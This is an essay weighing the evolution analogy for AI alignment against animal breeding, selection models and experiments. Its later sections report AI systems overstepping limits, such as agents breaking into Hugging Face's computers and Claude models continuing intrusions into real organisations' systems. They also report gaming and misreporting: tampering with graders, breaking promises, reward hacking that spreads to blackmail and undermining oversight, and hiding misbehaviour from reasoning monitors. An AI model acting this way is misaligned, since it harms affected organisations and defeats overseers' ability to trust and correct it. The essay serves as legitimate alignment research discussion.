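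Ev designed the learner on purpose, but much of what people do would surprise her. They avoid walking under ladders, care where Jupiter is in the sky, and have strong feelings about the exact design of a tattoo. Some take drugs to change their attention because they dislike the way Ev designed it.

Ev could have prevented some of these surprises by choosing her rewards better. She rewarded sweetness, and people who eat ice cream are pursuing it. This is a failure of outer alignment, and a designer who foresaw freezers might have avoided it. The attention drugs are more worrying because people who take them are changing a part of Ev's design that gets in the way of plans they formed themselves. Even if Ev had foreseen every invention, she would not have known which parts of her design people would want to change.

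Ev also had to write the drives before any brain had learned anything, so she could reward only what a simple circuit can detect, such as sugar on the tongue. Today's developers can wait until a network has learned from text what honesty is, and then reward answers that a grader judges to be honest. Byrnes's story applies best to systems that learn mainly by acting, under a reward that programmers wrote beforehand. If future AI systems work that way, his warning will apply more strongly to them than to present language models.

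Other defenders of the analogy think it doesn't matter how genes give rise to values, because selection still produced creatures that want things other than genetic fitness. This is enough to show that a creature's goals can differ from what it was selected for, and Pope's button shows that people's goals can also differ from their own rewards. But in *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir predicts that a superintelligence's goals will bear "no resemblance" to the loss function that produced it. That prediction is about how large the difference will be, which is affected by how the process shapes the goals.

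Suppose that the reward from people's brain circuits has a correlation of 0.7 with fitness, that people's values have a correlation of 0.7 with that reward, and that the two sets of errors are unrelated. The correlation between values and fitness is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Training an AI system involves only one such step, so if that step is equally accurate, the system's goals have a correlation of 0.7 with its training objective.

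Developers want the network to do what they intend, however, and the training objective may misstate their intentions. Counting from those intentions, there are again two steps, and the figure falls back to 0.49 if the objective matches the intentions no better than brain circuits match fitness. Developers should be able to do better, because they can choose an objective with their intentions in mind and correct it within weeks. The structural objection is therefore a reason to expect a smaller gap than in the human case, but not to expect none.

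### When the learner already has the concept

Pope argues that because our ancestors had no concept of fitness, none of them was more inclined than the rest to want it, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary. Turner similarly argues that in learning, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so it can't strengthen a thought that nobody has. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that early humans could not have worked out from what they saw and heard that DNA existed, so their genes would have had to supply a ready-made model of it.

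A language model already has the concept of kindness when reinforcement learning begins. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, an online essay about reinforcement learning from human feedback, proposes using that concept in training. It argues that training strengthens whatever process inside the network produced a rewarded answer. Suppose the model reads a conversation in which a very kind person is answering questions, then answers as that person would. Its understanding of kindness helps produce the answer, so rewarding the answer should strengthen kindness.

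This could fail with a cleverer model. If the model reasons that a kind answer will earn reward, training will strengthen that reasoning and do little to make the model kinder. The author therefore proposes starting this training before the model can reason this way, and improving its general abilities afterwards. If the model then solves mathematics problems because it wants to help, rewarding correct solutions should also strengthen that wish.

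One reader replied that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. The number of grandchildren is a very good proxy for fitness, yet selection didn't make it people's main goal. The reader likes the idea of having a couple of grandchildren but would rather have none than 100, and says that the desire to read books guides an ordinary day far more. If selection could turn any concept people understand into a goal, people should strongly want as many grandchildren as possible.

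The author answered that understanding is only one of several conditions. People must also sometimes act on the wish for more grandchildren, their plans must work, and genes must be able to make the wish stronger or weaker. The wish may not have helped enough for a forager who knew little about how to fulfill it. A language model with the goal of giving a helpful answer can do so at once and earn reward within minutes. The grandchildren example shows that having a concept doesn't guarantee having the goal, but the likely reason evolution didn't instill this goal applies much less to AI training.

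The reader suggested other reasons that might carry over from natural selection to AI training. Selection tends to adapt whatever already exists, and training may do the same. A network's weights are closer to its concepts than genes are to a person's, but the distance will grow if future systems do more of their learning after training. On this view, training on human feedback will still produce unreliable proxies for what developers want, though perhaps slightly better ones than people have for fitness.

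Another reader doubted that a model would learn to value kindness at all. This reader thinks a network is more likely to learn "pseudo-kindness", which is anything that looks like kindness in present conditions but would have nothing in common with it if a superintelligence pursued it as far as possible. One example is producing answers that users would call kind if asked. The reader thinks this is more likely because there are so many such proxies and real kindness is complicated. The essay's author replied that large language models predict human behaviour extremely well, so they must have a detailed concept of kindness somewhere.

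Predicting kind behavior well is evidence that a model understands kindness, but not that it is kind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has to get drunk to predict what a drunk person will say. Some concepts are also less clear than others. A reader of Pope's 2022 essay asked how developers could train an AI system to value doing what is right, when professional philosophers still disagree about what that means. A model trained on all their arguments will have learned many versions of the concept, and developers may not be able to say which one they want it to adopt.

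The essay recommends training mainly for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, because a powerful system might pursue a slightly wrong idea of kindness to extremes. A roughly corrigible system that realised it could be more helpful with more computers might still decline to take them, because doing so without permission would not be corrigible. People would then have time to correct its other mistakes. The second reader thinks that few versions of corrigibility would be stable in this way, and that many proxies for it would stop working as the system became more intelligent. Neither the essay nor the second reader had experimental evidence about how close to full corrigibility a system has to be for this to work.

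A language model can also learn the concept of a high score. Text about machine learning explains what reward is, how graders work and how earlier systems gamed their tests. After a model has learned from such text, further training could make a high score its goal instead of kindness.

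## Blind selection compared with deliberate breeding

A developer who suspects that a model has made a high score its goal can test the model in new situations, look for signs of the goal inside the network, change what the grader rewards, or go back to an earlier copy and train it differently. During human evolution, nobody checked what early humans wanted, changed the criterion for selection when they turned out to like sex for its own sake, or saved an earlier version to go back to.

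Animal breeders can do most of this. A farmer who finds that a sheepdog bites the sheep stops breeding from it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky that breeding is therefore a better comparison than natural selection, and that this comparison leaves the outcome much more open.

Christiano imagines people breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility. He expects the humans they bred would quite probably be friendly and corrigible as long as their abilities stayed within the present human range. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might not fail until abilities were far beyond ours. These are guesses about an experiment nobody has tried, but we can't infer from natural selection's record what selection would produce if someone intelligent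 directed it.

A later forum post uses the comparison to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. It points out that breeders choose an animal's surroundings as well as its parents. People bred dogs to behave well in particular homes and fields, not to maximise their descendants everywhere, so it makes sense to judge dogs by how well they get on with people. By that standard they are a fairly good result. Dogs are calmer than wolves, and the breeds that attack without provocation are mostly ones that people bred for aggression.

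The post also compares breeding with human learning, which many critics of the natural selection analogy prefer. Parents cannot switch off the enjoyment people sometimes get from cruelty or a successful lie, but breeders and developers can decide what to reward. But according to the post, a superintelligent dog could be devoted to its owner and still be a disaster, because it might replace people with owners it liked even better, which no real dog has been able to do.

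### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict their results with a short formula:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average. Heritability is the fraction of that advantage that their offspring keep on average. If foxes average 2 on a ten-point scale of tameness, the chosen parents average 5, and heritability is 0.3, then

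response = 0.3 × (5 − 2) = 0.9

and the next generation averages 2.9.

The formula is Price's selection term with imperfect inheritance added, and it applies equally well when a hard winter determines which animals breed. A breeder's advantage is that she controls the selection differential. She can breed from the tamest 5% instead of the tamest half, and the next year she can select for a different trait.

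A developer who trains twenty networks and copies the best one keeps all of its weights, so inheritance is perfect. But if half of that network's lead on the test came from luck, its copies will have only half that lead when they are tested again.

### Foxes and hens

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness in Siberia, starting with 130 animals from fur farms. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the method in 1999. From the time each pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food and tried to stroke it. The team usually bred from no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. Pups in the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs, made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth, and 70% to 80% of pups after forty years.

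The foxes also changed in ways that nobody had selected for. About 12% had a white patch on the head, compared with 0.7% of ordinary farm foxes, and more of them had curly tails. Many biologists concluded that breeding for tameness also produces the look of a domestic animal.

In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues questioned this conclusion. They traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and found photographs from the 1920s of tame foxes with white patches. The experiment therefore didn't start with wild animals, and some of the supposed side effects predated it. This weakens the claim about appearance much more than the claim about behaviour. A second line, which the institute bred for aggression, became more hostile, so selection did change how the foxes treated people. Some of the foxes already showed the behaviour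 the breeders wanted, an advantage that AI developers share.

The results of breeding depend heavily on what the breeder measures. Hens in crowded cages often peck one another to death. In the 1980s William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, housed each family of hens in a shared cage and selected whole cages for breeding instead of individual birds. The annual death rate fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen rose from 91 a year to 237, mainly because the hens lived longer.

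Two breeders can both select for egg production and get different results if one measures individual hens and the other measures whole cages. In an invented example, nine peaceful hens in one cage lay 250 eggs each, for a total of 2,250. In another cage, a bully lays 270, but her bullying reduces her eight companions to 230 each, for a total of 2,110. A breeder who picks the best layer in the second cage picks the bully, while a breeder who picks the best cage excludes her.

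Muir's method worked well partly because the hens in each cage were relatives, so a cage's good performance was a reliable sign of good genes. Developers who train groups of AI agents to work together face a similar choice. Rewarding each agent for its own output may favour agents that get in the others' way, while rewarding the whole group avoids this but makes it harder to tell which agents helped.

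### What breeders get without asking

Breeding has also produced serious problems. Bulldogs have such large heads and narrow hips that, in a survey of British pedigree dogs published in 2010, about 86% of their litters needed a caesarean. Breeders of meat chickens wanted fast growth, so they selected birds by weight, which also gave the birds enormous appetites. Farmers have to ration the feed of young birds kept for breeding, often to less than half of what they would eat, because birds that eat freely become too fat to breed well.

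One member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, used a similar argument against Christiano's comparison. Deer can hardly tell orange from green, so a tiger's coat hides it from them even though people see it easily. Developers may likewise miss a property of an AI system that their tests don't measure but that will matter later. Dog breeders began with a familiar animal and could change it only a little at a time, whereas a neural network could turn out to be almost anything that passes the tests.

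A critic replied that training favours simple solutions over strange ones. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English, yet training has produced networks that write it fluently. This is a good answer to the claim that a network could be almost anything, but it doesn't settle whether the simplest solution is the one developers want. A simple solution that exploits a grader's mistakes would be the kind of tiger the MIRI employee had in mind.

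Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Even if a system passes 3,000 independent tests in a row, its developers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tries. That still allows up to 10,000 failures over ten million tasks.

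The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whom they were answering, agrees that this is a risk. But he points out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing anything about genes. That was reasonably safe, however, because one bad dog can do only so much damage and can't read about how its breeder chooses.

Intelligence makes this difference larger. The NESS (2026), a science blog, notes that humans have never bred an animal cleverer than themselves. Müller and his co-authors argued in an earlier paper that breeders usually choose traits that don't affect human control over the animal, such as fur colour or the taste of milk. Müller and his co-authors expect people to select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control".

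They understate what breeders have done, since tameness is largely a matter of control and the Siberian team selected almost entirely for tameness. Boudry's own answer, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. A system that can write software and persuade people has many more ways to avoid correction, so we can learn little about it from chess computers.

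### Where a wish to dominate would come from

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that the human desire for dominance comes from evolution, not intelligence. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he pointed out that being clever is different from wanting something. Humans have both intelligence and a desire to beat their rivals because natural selection is competitive and shaped both. Engineers who build an intelligent system don't need to give it that desire.

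Boudry agrees and thinks the word "goal" causes much of the confusion. An animal's drives stay with it in every situation and are tied to its survival, while a computer's goals are narrow targets that somebody gave it. A language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything.

This is a good reason not to expect a taste for power to appear automatically as systems become more capable. But a system could also seek power because, as MIRI argues, power helps with almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry finds this argument weak and speculative. But Pinker's point about evolution doesn't address the argument, because his point concerns what a system wants for its own sake.

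Human drives could also reach AI systems through what people have written. Boudry attributes apparent deception and blackmail by language models to their training on text by and about people who deceive each other. The models therefore continue a story about a rogue AI by following the conventions of the genre. If that is right, natural selection has influenced the models by shaping the people who wrote their training data.

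Boudry thinks the result only looks like deception, since the model has nothing to gain, though he accepts that the appearance can be worrying. Whether the deception is real or apparent matters less when a model has access to real computers. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe an evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion was real whatever the agents wanted, though it isn't evidence that they wanted to dominate.

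### Will competition make AI selfish?

Hendrycks predicts that selection will act among AI systems themselves and make them selfish, even if no developer wants this. Companies that take more time over safety may lose to companies that don't. Evolution usually favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a creature's own kind to spread at the expense of others, so Hendrycks expects competition to favour it in AI too.

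Using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply in *The Selfish Machine* that a process becomes less typically Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but people with foresight select the systems, and they generally prefer obedient, harmless ones. Even a fiercely competitive market could therefore favour docile AI, as the market for pets favours docile dogs. They agree with Hendrycks that systems which "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

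Müller and colleagues make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray started it with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, though nobody had set out to produce them. They had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead.

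They think some current methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving in this direction. In that system, software agents rewrite their own code, and the better versions produce more offspring. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming tests used to judge which versions are better.

The breeder is harder to identify once anyone can copy and alter a model. Müller and colleagues point out that users, hobbyists and criminals all select for different things, and that a platform may favour whatever keeps people's attention. Boudry replies that crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of separate breeders, and that such varied preferences make AI systems less likely to all become selfish. If a company breeds a system to be addictive, he blames the company, as with cigarettes.

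Human choice protects against unwanted traits only when the people choosing notice those traits and care about them. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Similarly, millions of users who each keep the chatbot they find most agreeable could produce a very flattering one, although none of them wanted flattery to spread.

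Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, and supports a ban on releasing systems that copy themselves. Müller and colleagues add that trying to remove such systems would favour those hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In their reply, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other machines to do so. Boudry expects an arms race like the one against computer viruses, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. He argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. In a footnote he acknowledges an exception, our ancestors' extermination of several species of large animals, which is the kind of case that people worried about superintelligent AI fear.

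One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs differ from wolves because they descend from animals that people bred, and that they still tend to wag their tails and lick people. An AI system that escaped would also start with whatever its developers had trained into it.

Regulators would need a way to recognise the change from breeding to an ecosystem before it is complete. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore propose assessing a system's ability to evolve as well as its other capabilities. They want measurable thresholds, without which the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem would be hard to apply.

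### Models of selection among AI systems

Boudry also argues that deception hurts an AI system's prospects, because companies retrain systems that deceive people. This is true only of deception that companies detect. Three mathematical models from 2026 describe what happens when the people or automatic tests that select AI systems sometimes misjudge them.

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gives each simulated AI model a set of beliefs, each with a test score and a true value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, and the term doesn't imply any intent to deceive. Models with higher scores leave more copies. If score and value are unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start, and selection raises this to about 35% because it favours beliefs that score well, half of which are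 harmful. If score and value match perfectly, deceptive beliefs disappear.

Eicher then tried several remedies. When the evaluators gradually improved at recognising harmful beliefs, the share of deceptive beliefs ended 4.4 percentage points lower than without the change, but test scores also fell. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs made the models slightly less beneficial. Combining both remedies with random mutation cut deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points, with no significant loss of score. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so part of the combination may be unnecessary. Eicher's model also treats beliefs as separate items whose effects add up, which is a crude picture of a neural network.

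Breeding changes more fundamentally if AI systems design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) finds that long-run success then depends on how well a system's descendants design further descendants, not just on how many copies the system itself leaves. The measure is a geometric mean over generations, so a lineage that averages four copies per system in one generation and one in the next has a long-run factor of 2. Fitness need not rise in this model and can fall to zero. But it reaches the highest attainable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of making a "locked" copy of itself.

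Higher fitness doesn't guarantee that people benefit. If usefulness to people is correlated with fitness but not identical to it, and the harm a system can do has no limit, catastrophe can happen even at maximum fitness. Systems evolve both real usefulness and deception if both add to fitness. The paper tentatively recommends letting systems reproduce based on their performance on well-defined computing tasks rather than people's opinions of them. This would remove the reward for charming the judges. But such tasks can test only what someone could define, and honesty and kindness are much harder to check automatically than a calculation.

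Lo and Zhao ask when an AI system would benefit from helping people. Their model contains families of AI copies that share weights and equipment, so a single fault or power failure can affect a whole family at once. In a normal round of training and use, a copy can use everything it earns to make more copies, or give up a fraction *c* of it to provide a service to people. With probability *p*, a shock occurs instead, and the copies need help to recover. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s*, which is more than a half, and a self-serving one with probability 1 − *s*. The copies may also be able to restore themselves, and *a* is their capacity to do so divided by people's capacity.

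If people help only after shocks, the share of helpful behaviour that grows fastest in the long run is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

with a negative result counting as zero and anything above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of helpfulness as insurance, which is the bet-hedging of Brennan and colleagues' model in another setting. The second is lost because people sometimes restore the wrong copies, and the third because copies that can restore themselves have less need of people. If shocks come in 2% of rounds and helping costs 10% of a copy's earnings, the formula gives these results.

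| How often people judge correctly | AI's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 21% | 0 |

So people have to judge very accurately, and the AI systems have to remain very dependent on them. Even then, helpful behaviour makes up only a fifth of the total, because insurance against a rare event isn't worth much.

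Rewards in normal times are far more effective. If people judge correctly 95% of the time, a reward worth about 11% of a copy's normal earnings is enough to make fully helpful behaviour the best strategy. If they judge correctly only 60% of the time, the reward has to be worth 50% of those earnings. Customers who pay for useful work already provide something like this reward.

Lo and Zhao then show how these conditions can disappear. Once AI systems get more protection from investing in their own repairs than from serving people, helpfulness drops to zero all at once. Growth alone can have the same effect, because if people's capacity to help is fixed while the number of copies keeps rising, each copy gets less help and pleasing people matters less. People may also stop checking how AI systems behave. Careful judges do the work while everyone shares the benefit, so people who don't bother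 can outcompete them. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among humans over generations, which is much too slow to matter here, but companies and governments can neglect a shared task within a year.

Punishing self-serving systems helps only within limits, because weak penalties don't deter them and strong ones can give them more reason to fake compliance or evade control. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it. Some helpful behaviour may also survive without preventing a decline in the human population, if the self-serving share does enough harm.

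The model counts helpful and self-serving actions and leaves out what the systems want, so it can't distinguish a system that cares about people from one that helps them for the reward. It also assumes that copies in a family act independently, which is doubtful if they have the same weights and instructions. Its results about control apply even to systems that start out well. When restrictions end, helpfulness gradually falls to whatever level people's ordinary rewards support. Feral dogs may stay friendly for many generations, but a generation in this model lasts only three months to a year.

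## What experiments on AI systems show about learned goals

Mathematical models of selection can count what AI systems do, but they can't identify the systems' goals. To do that, researchers have to put a trained system in a situation where its training objective and a likely proxy require different actions, and see which it follows. Such experiments provide evidence on three predictions of the evolution analogy: that training produces systems that pursue proxies, that these proxies diverge from the training objective when the environment changes, and that developers won't notice and correct this in time.

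### The coin at the end of the level

The idea circulated for years before Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it in a trained system, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

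Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would just be incompetent. To tell the two cases apart, they compare how probable an agent's route would be if it had a goal and if it had none. In a small test grid, a competent route to the wrong square was about 8 million times as probable if the agent had a goal, while a route that got stuck was more probable if it had none.

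An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it often, because the coin may lie in its way. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's score is not strong evidence that it was looking for coins, because it may have done slightly better only by having learned to avoid monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. An agent that always runs right would earn about 9.9 per level on average, against 10 for one that seeks coins, if it touched about half of the randomly placed coins. Small advantages like this add up in training, as they do in natural selection. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and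 the agent then found coins wherever they were.

The variety has to be of the right kind, however. The original training levels differed in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always in the same place. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The agent kept using the corner as a guide even after the researchers began placing the cheese at random in a region around it, and relied on the corner less only when that region was quite large.

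A third game is closer to the human case. The agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Similarly, people whose ancestors seldom had enough fat still seek it out in supermarkets, where there is more than they need.

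The CoinRun agent's actions also diverged from its own estimate of reward. Training produced one component that chooses actions and another that estimates how much reward to expect. The estimator assigned a high value to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest value to the spot just before the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Its behaviour was a proxy for the estimator's values, which were themselves a proxy for the actual reward. People's values can similarly differ both from what their reward circuits respond to and from fitness.

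The CoinRun experiment supports the first two predictions in a very simple setting. It counts against the third, because the researchers found the fault by moving the coin and greatly reduced it by changing 2% of the training levels. But they already knew what to move, and the agent had learned only from the game, whereas a language model has read about users, developers and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

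### Siding with the grader

Language models now also take shortcuts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write a test's expected answers directly into their programs or tamper with the test itself, sometimes despite instructions not to. It cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that the model's written reasoning included a justification in 72% of such episodes. A model that cheats may have learned a few specific tricks or a general goal of getting the grader's approval.

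Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from a helpful one, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what developers want. Developers also can't separate the two goals by changing the task, as they can by moving the coin in CoinRun. The grader determines the reward, so no training task can give a model less reward for pleasing the grader than for being helpful. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) avoided this problem by changing what models believed about the grader.

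They could have described the grader's preferences in the instructions, but capable models sometimes recognise this as a test and act as they think the tester would like. Instead, they trained each copy of a model on roughly 9,000 invented articles, memos and manuals. In one set of documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code, say, and users prefer double ones. A second set reverses the preferences, and a second copy of the model trains on that. The measure is then

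gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

If the first copy uses single quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers chose points of style with no right answer, so that only the two parties' preferences would favour either choice.

An earlier design failed because it described only one party's wishes at a time. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too. Describing two parties with conflicting wishes removed this ambiguity.

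Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models that they had trained to please users, the grader and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other tests, it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, not their method. They may be right, but it is safer to use the method to compare versions of one model than to decide which party a single model serves.

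They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. None had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against the leadership and against an invented European law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. All versions behaved much the same in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so a general rise in responsiveness to documents does not alone explain the increase.

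The choice of quotation marks matters little, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its work only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

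| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 to 1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 to 1 |

The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents did not teach it to deceive. The 9% is more revealing because it shows that the model mostly kept its word once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the opposite. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

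This result is awkward for the analogy. The grader's approval is a proxy for what developers intend, and later versions followed it more closely. But approval is nearly the same as the training objective, so a reward-seeking model resembles a creature that wanted grandchildren, which natural selection never produced. The result therefore counts against the general claim that training for a target doesn't produce a mind that aims at it. That is little comfort to developers, because the target was the grader's verdict and not what they wanted. This is mainly a failure of outer alignment, which has no counterpart in human evolution.

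The experiment doesn't show whether the late version valued approval for its own sake or only as a means to another goal, as a schemer does in Redwood Research's description.

The trend also comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. It fits van der Weij and colleagues' prediction that varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, but one run can't confirm that prediction. Some support comes from results for two further models, which Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by altering the tests. On one question of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the models' cheating methods, so both models seem to have learned something more general than those methods, although Kimi K2.5 seems to have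 learned much less of it.

### When cheating spreads

Training can also change behaviour that the grader never scored. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave in other ways that training had not rewarded. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models reasoned about undesirable goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight.

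The most reliable remedy was to present cheating as acceptable in the training instructions. The models still learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour did not follow. Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding cheating also strengthens bad character. Permission to cheat weakens that association, much as people who learn to bluff at poker don't usually become liars at home.

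Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests that a correct program would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, including how often the model framed a colleague or used blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned at about the same time. Models whose instructions included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also learned to cheat, but ended up about as well behaved as models that never learned to cheat.

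They also tried to give a model this attitude beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This seemed to work, since the model spoke favourably of cheating, defended its view in debates and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the other model's five scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so if the documents had no effect, the group of four would contain the four highest scores less than 1% of the time.

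Developers could have missed this failure, because asking the model for its views before the second stage of training would have led them to expect the wrong result. The method did work for a connection the model had not already learned. After training on documents in which cheats judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat began to reason that way about ethics. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They tested one model and one set of tasks, and more documents or a different kind of training might have worked better.

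Other researchers have found less spread, or none. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, partly reproduced the effect in other models, but at low rates and with wide margins of error. Jose and Stastny note that the institute's team also found no measurable benefit from reframing the cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding tasks. Both models learned to cheat, even on tasks built quite differently from those in training, but neither became egregiously misaligned. A model that learns to cheat on some tasks may fairly easily start cheating on others, but whether it also becomes malicious seems to depend on the model and the training.

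Human evolution gives no reason to expect a model that learns to cheat to change its other behaviour as well. This more closely resembles a breeder selecting for one trait and getting others along with it, but here the connection between traits probably comes from what people have written about cheats. Developers can therefore sometimes weaken the connection by adding a sentence that tells the model what its behaviour means, which has no equivalent in natural selection.

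### Models that explained away the evidence

Researchers designed the situations in these experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four unplanned incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. The exercises ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models.

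Anthropic found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. According to the assessment, the most serious case was that of Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not.

The investigators tested whether the model could have recognized that the systems were real. They showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. The investigators also restarted the model just before a harmful decision, with stronger signs that the target was real. It then acknowledged that the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but was about as likely to go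 ahead. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real made it abandon that course.

The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since reading the reminder. It seems to have kept going partly because it had already started on a plan.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part, so stronger evidence that the company was real made no difference. When the investigators added a notice that access was forbidden, the share of reruns in which the model kept interacting with the company's system fell from 69% to 23%. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

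The incidents support the prediction about changed environments, though not in the form the human case suggests. Many of the models' training tasks take place in simulations, so the models were usually right to conclude during training that they were in one. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased them towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. If so, a belief that was accurate in training became dangerous outside it. But Anthropic could not identify a definite cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

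The models showed no sign of a strange hidden goal. Each kept to the exercise it had been given, and none tried to hide what it had done. The incidents are evidence that a system can pursue an assigned task past the limits its developers intended, which is misalignment.

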